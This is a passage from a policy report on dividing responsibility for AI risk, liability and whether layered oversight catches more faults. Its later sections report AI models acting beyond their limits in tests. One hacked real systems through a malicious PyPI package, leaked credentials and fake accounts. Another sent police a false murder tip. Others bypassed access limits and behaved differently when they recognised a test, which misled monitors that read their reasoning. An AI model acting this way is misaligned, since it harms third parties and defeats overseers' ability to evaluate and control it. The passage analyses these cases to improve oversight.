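A finding can also get lost between departments. Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice deals with this by dividing the responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

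| Responsibility | What it involves | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Watching over the way the company assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and carrying out risk assessments | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who may not also run research or products |
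| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

A company that follows this model counts as having met the measure, though companies may divide responsibilities in other suitable ways. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a culture in which employees feel able to raise concerns.

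Suppose a red team finds that a new model will help strangers break into hospital networks. The head of research owns the risk and must get it fixed. The chief risk officer checks whether the fix works. Internal audit checks whether the company regularly responds to such findings, and reports to the board's risk committee. If the head of research sets the finding aside to launch on time, the chief risk officer and internal audit each have a duty that might bring it to light. This arrangement resembles the three lines of defence in corporate risk management, with the board's role also specified.

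The division of responsibilities was evidently hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was published on 28 October, more than fifteen months after the Code. It concentrates on the measure that defines the four responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the findings to set out priorities and a detailed checklist for companies.

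Commitment 8 does not name the person who can halt a release when the four disagree. The risk owner is also normally the executive who gains most from launching the product. A company could reduce this problem by giving oversight to an independent council that can delay a launch. The Code permits such a council, which would closely resemble an ethics committee, but does not require one.

The commitment covers only the most advanced models, so A and the vendor of the hospital's ranking software have no equivalent instructions, though they may need them just as much. At the Seoul seminar in November, Kang Ji-won advised companies to connect responsibilities now scattered across departments and to check for risks from the planning stage instead of relying on a legal review just before launch.

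### In-house systems and software that acts in many steps

The seminar also covered cases in which every company can deny responsibility. In one, a bank builds its own loan-screening software and may argue that it does not "provide" AI. According to 김, Kang warned that a test based only on whether a company uses AI internally or supplies it to others could leave the people affected unprotected.

The EU's definitions avoid this problem. A company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name for its own use is a provider, so the bank would be both provider and deployer. South Korea's credit-information law also gives loan applicants a right to ask about automated assessments, so the gap is narrower for banks than for a hospital that writes its own ranking tool.

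Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, raised the harder problem of AI agents. An agent may make and carry out several decisions within seconds, so it is difficult to establish afterwards which step went wrong. For example, C might replace its scoring software with an agent that reads applications, searches the web for each candidate, writes a shortlist and sends the rejections. If the agent found a fraud conviction belonging to another person with D's name, each company involved could offer a defence. The model's developer could say that the model summarised the page correctly, and the search company could say that the page was genuine. The firm that assembled the agent could say that C switched on the web search, and C could reply that it never saw the page.

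Jeong proposed separating the roles of those involved and keeping records from which investigators can reconstruct events. Lawmakers would also have to decide who is responsible for a model that worked well when delivered but became faulty after further training or an update. Asking people to approve every step would defeat the purpose of an agent, but a check at the end may come too late. Jeong therefore wanted rules on which actions need approval beforehand. An obvious choice would be to require approval before C's agent sends a rejection.

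The AI Act addresses part of this. It requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically. A company takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies such a system or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. Park notes that neither the Framework Act nor its guidelines specify how duties move in such cases. Even under the EU rule, C and the firm that assembled the agent may disagree about whether switching on a web search was a substantial change.

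### Who pays the victim

Compensation depends on other laws, which treat a patient and a job applicant differently. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A patient injured by faulty ranking software can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so D, the job applicant, cannot get compensation under it.

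D would have to sue C under equality law, which entitles victims of discrimination in hiring to effective compensation. If D can show facts that suggest discrimination, C has to prove there was none. The most useful fact, the difference between 5% and 30%, is in C's files. In 2012 the EU's highest court ruled that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, though a judge may take the employer's silence into account.

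A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such cases easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law with Benifei and with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Uuk says that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in protection when a large company's experiments harm people or European businesses. The Hugging Face break-in is an example. Product liability protects only individuals, and the models were still in testing, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on its contracts or on general law.

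Britain has similar gaps. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in the country's control of AI. They include mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop, and liability and redress, which correspond to three of the four tasks.

In South Korea, D could rely on the ban on sex discrimination in hiring, but would have the same difficulty obtaining C's figures. The injured patient might be worse off than in the EU, because South Korea's product-liability law covers manufactured goods and lawyers disagree about whether software by itself counts. Jeong told the seminar that the Framework Act does not adequately address redress and damages, and suggested working out how to connect it with existing liability law and insurance. Insurance would help most where several companies share the blame, since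 the victim could be paid before the companies resolved their dispute over liability. But Jeong also warned against adding rules just because a problem seems likely, and wanted the government to study the social and economic effects before legislating.

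## Whether several layers catch more than one

Dividing oversight among testers, committees and authorities makes sense only if together they correct more harm than any one of them would alone. In theory, a few imperfect checks can together catch almost everything, but checkers often overlook the same faults, and their findings may not reach anyone who can act on them.

### The argument in numbers

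The case for layers rests on four premises:

1. Each layer misses some harms.
2. The layers miss different harms.
3. What one layer finds reaches someone able to act.
4. The gain exceeds the cost.

Hardly anyone disputes that every layer misses something. How many faults escape all the layers depends partly on whether the misses are independent, meaning that a fault that escapes one layer is no more likely than any other to escape the next. Suppose a product has 100 faults, of which the red team misses 30, the ethics committee 40 and the regulator 50. If the misses are independent, about 6 faults escape all three (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06).

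However, if the committee and the regulator see only the red team's report, they miss whatever the red team missed, so at least 30 faults go undetected.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose 20 of the faults are invisible to all three layers, perhaps because the layers rely on the same hospital records. The layers still miss 30, 40 and 50 faults respectively, so they miss 10, 20 and 30 of the 80 visible ones. If those misses are independent, about one visible fault escapes all three layers (80 × 10/80 × 20/80 × 30/80 ≈ 0.9), so about 21 faults escape in total. More checks of the same kind could catch only that one visible fault, and somebody would have to look at different records to find any of the other 20.

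The last column of the table assumes that companies correct only half of the faults that the layers find:

| Invented case, 100 faults | Missed by all | Found | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 6 | 94 | 47 |
| 20 faults invisible to everyone | About 21 | About 79 | About 40 |
| Everyone relies on the red team's report | At least 30 | At most 70 | At most 35 |

A red team working alone could match the 47 corrections of the independent case if the company fixed just over two-thirds of the 70 faults the team found. A legislator with a limited budget might therefore do more good by making companies act on existing findings than by adding another layer.

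The cost per correction also depends on whether the layers are independent. If they are, the regulator finds 6 faults that the others missed, and the company corrects 3 of them. If the regulator's review costs €60,000, each extra correction costs €20,000. If the regulator only rereads the red team's report, the review costs about the same but leads to no extra corrections.

### Shared blind spots

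In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 programs, which students had written separately to the same specification, on a million test cases each. Several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separate teams can make similar mistakes because they find the same parts of a problem difficult.

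Layers of oversight share a further blind spot when AI models recognise that they are being tested. In its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic declined to publish full results for scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often written that it thought the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

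OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports more signs that the model detects when it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's predecessor, cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, the developer's red team, a state institute and an outside assessor could all wrongly pass it for the same reason. Volkswagen designed its diesel cars to do something similar. Their software detected the official laboratory test and fully controlled emissions only then, so repeating the test would not have exposed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring them on the road, and published their results in 2014. The equivalent for AI would be checking how models behave in real use. An ethics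 committee is less exposed to this problem because it mostly judges plans, but it cannot see how the finished model behaves.

Blind spots can also spread from a model to the software that monitors it. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, was supposed to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network during a hacking exercise. It was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly stated that this was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

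Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have caught the incident. Those that read the model's reasoning would have missed it, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The company's new live monitors, which block dangerous actions, reliably catch such behaviour, and the hacking safeguards that ship with Claude Fable 5 would also have blocked it. Because Anthropic already knew what to look for, these results may overstate how well the monitors work. Still, they suggest that pairing a monitor that reads reasoning with one that watches actions gives more protection than two monitors that read the same reasoning.

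Anthropic then recreated parts of the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The UK institute AISI also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model it had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the institute disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If awareness explains it, both layers have seen the same misleading result. But the disagreement also supports having two layers, since a single tester might have published only one explanation.

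### Who noticed the Anthropic incidents

In an automated test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site did not describe the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

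Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic published the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". By the dates given, they learned of it after 81 days.

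None of the three layers outside the company's own testing appears to have noticed the error. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in their records marked as spam. The website had therefore kept the tip from investigators, but no one could have learned from a spam label that an AI company's test had gone wrong.

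It is also hard to identify anyone outside Anthropic who had a duty to look, or a law that clearly required the company to report. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for the most advanced models both mostly require reports of actual harm, and nobody was hurt. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's small models and may not meet the computing thresholds in those rules.

The report of 9 October also covers models that exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. Some cases involved federal, state or local government websites. Cross (2026) writes in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice versions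 of the site failed to load. If someone had caught the May applications, the company might have prevented the ones in August.

Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact, which is plausible for a tip marked as spam and a batch of incomplete forms. It briefed the White House, notified the agencies and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The White House's new AI task force then demanded that companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents, calling this "not optional". The demand establishes who must report, but only after the fact, and it is weaker than a statute that defines an incident and sets a deadline and a penalty.

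### When each layer relies on another

In four incidents, including the break-in by Mythos 5, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during exercises built by the same outside partner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone to intervene if anyone had been watching. Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that its models might behave this badly.

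These incidents support a common objection to layering, that each party may assume another is doing the work. A company may trust its contractor to isolate a test, the contractor may trust the company to monitor it, and a regulator may trust both.

Anthropic's review of its hacking tests offers good evidence for an extra layer. In July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January. It found the missing records in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate independently. Preparing for the outside review had exposed a gap before the reviewers gave any verdict. A wider search of roughly 481 million records then found no other case of similar severity.

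Outside testers can also cause harm. AISI ran Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times with the model's hacking safeguards off and internet access deliberately on, which was then AISI's normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of the runs, about 21%, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one, it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. AISI found and published the problem, as an oversight body should. But each additional tester adds a place where a dangerous model may run without its usual safeguards, a risk that calculations like the one above leave out.

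The best reply to the objection is to specify in advance who watches what, and to connect detection directly to action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This cuts the time between detection and correction to seconds, but only for problems the designers expected.

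### Evidence from medicine, aviation and banking

Hospitals have tested extra checks more carefully than AI companies have. *Pharmacist Participation on Physician Rounds and Adverse Drug Events in the Intensive Care Unit* (Leape et al., 1999) examined what happened when a pharmacist joined doctors on their rounds. Preventable harm from prescribing errors fell from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days, while a comparison unit showed no such fall. The study covered only one hospital, but its results fit the premises well, since the pharmacist knew things about drugs that the doctors did not, and the doctors accepted 362 of 366 recommendations.

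Adding a second person with the same training can achieve much less. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 (1%) were checked independently. In nearly all the others, the first nurse told the second what to expect. The researchers found no significant link between required double checks and fewer errors. A regulator who starts with the vendor's summary of a product is in much the same position as a second nurse who has been told what to expect.

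Layers can also contradict each other. In 2002 a passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. The jet's crew received an instruction to climb from their onboard warning system and an instruction to descend from an air traffic controller, who did not know about the first. They followed the controller, and the collision killed 71 people. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots must follow the onboard system. AI laws seldom settle such conflicts. An ethics committee might tell the vendor of the hospital's ranking software to collect data on patients' migration history, while a privacy regulator tells the vendor to delete that data.

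The German payments company Wirecard shows how little several layers may achieve if they depend on the same documents. It had a supervisory board, outside auditors and a state regulator, and it owned a supervised bank. In 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that for years Wirecard's auditors had relied on papers from third parties instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly whether it held the money. In 2019, when the newspaper published allegations of fraud, the German regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

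The hospital studies deserve more weight than the two disasters, which are famous because everything went wrong. People rarely write about the accidents and frauds that a second check prevented. No comparable study has measured how many more faults in AI systems three layers catch than one does.

### False reassurance, cost and capture

Extra checks may make people less careful. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, calls this "social shirking" and says that guards may pay less attention when they know others are on duty. A nurse who hears that testers, a committee and a ministry have all approved the ranking software may likewise be less willing to question it.

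One remedy is to report what nobody has checked. In *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, Janssen (2026) proposes a red team that examines the assumptions behind a company's AI plans and grades the evidence for each as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. An "unknown" counts as a finding. A hospital board that saw "unknown" beside the claim that the software works for patients with short records would find it harder to treat the approval as a guarantee. Janssen states that the method has not been validated and that its findings do not establish safety.

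Small firms have a different complaint, which is that the cost of each layer falls more heavily on them. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by as much as 17%. These are upper estimates, and they cover the whole Act rather than layering alone. But answering similar questions from a tester, a committee and an inspector would still be a noticeable expense for a vendor with twelve employees.

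Letting one set of documents serve every layer saves money by making the layers less independent. Several laws already do something like this. China, for example, lets some projects skip a second ethics review if another procedure covers the same issues. A better compromise would be for the vendor to hand over its data and system once, while each layer chooses its own cases to examine. This would spare the vendor from filling in three forms and keep the regulator from repeating the red team's omissions.

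Critics also warn of capture, in which overseers come to serve the companies they oversee. Ethics committees are the clearest case, since companies appoint them, but Janssen notes that red teams can also become dependent on their clients. In Janssen's scheme, a board committee commissions the red team, managers may correct factual errors but not rewrite findings, and the team reports any refusal of access. The scheme also excludes anyone with a financial interest in carrying out the plan.

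Such rules cannot change the fact that relatively few people understand frontier models and that these people often change employers. The Carnegie report on California's law by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues lists 18 authors and advisers. Since working on it, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives incident reports under the law. None of these moves is evidence of bias, and governments need staff who know the industry. But the more often testers, companies and authorities recruit from the same group, the more likely they are to share assumptions. Layering still offers some protection, because a company would have to influence several bodies instead of one. That protection is strongest when some overseers come from outside the field, such as emergency physicians or patients' groups.

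### One strong authority, the courts or sector regulators

Some people would rather have a single body with real power. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Such a body could correct more faults than several layers do, even if it found fewer. In the invented example, a licensing authority that missed half of the 100 faults but had the company repair every fault it found would correct 50. Three independent layers whose findings led to repairs only half the time would correct 47.

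In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly declined to approve thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. But drug licensing is one layer among several, since the authority relies on companies' trials, on the ethics boards that approve those trials and on doctors who report side effects after approval. The authority's distinctive power is to refuse approval. An AI licensing authority without similar sources would have to trust the applicant's file, and a mistaken approval would apply everywhere at once.

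Others would let companies choose their own precautions but make them pay for the harm they cause. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove negligence, and for extra damages in smaller cases that could have become catastrophes. These rules would give companies a reason to look for faults without requiring officials to inspect every product. They would do little about the false tip in Philadelphia, which caused no loss that anyone would be likely to sue over.

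The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works poorly if a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, and that regulation works poorly if officials know much less than the company about the risk. All three conditions can hold for AI. A small vendor could not compensate every patient whom its software ranked too low, most of those patients would never learn why they had waited so long, and the ministry would know less than the vendor about the training data. Shavell concluded that society should often use both liability and regulation, which for AI would mean keeping the courts as a further layer.

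Leaving AI to existing sector regulators is the cheapest alternative to introduce, and the UK government chose it in a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. A medicines regulator already knows how hospitals work and can judge whether a wrong ranking is dangerous, so it may supervise the ranking software better than any general AI authority. But companies can exploit the boundaries between categories. Yew and colleagues cite a small Chrysler car from 2001 whose design let it count as a light truck under less demanding environmental rules.

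Sector regulators are also poorly placed to notice a fault in a model that many industries use. If the same model misjudges patients with short medical records, loan applicants with short credit histories and job applicants with gaps in their careers, three regulators may each receive one puzzling complaint. A small central office that collected incident reports from all of them could notice the pattern without having to license models. It would also have been an obvious place for Anthropic to report a false murder tip, which fits none of the usual sectors.
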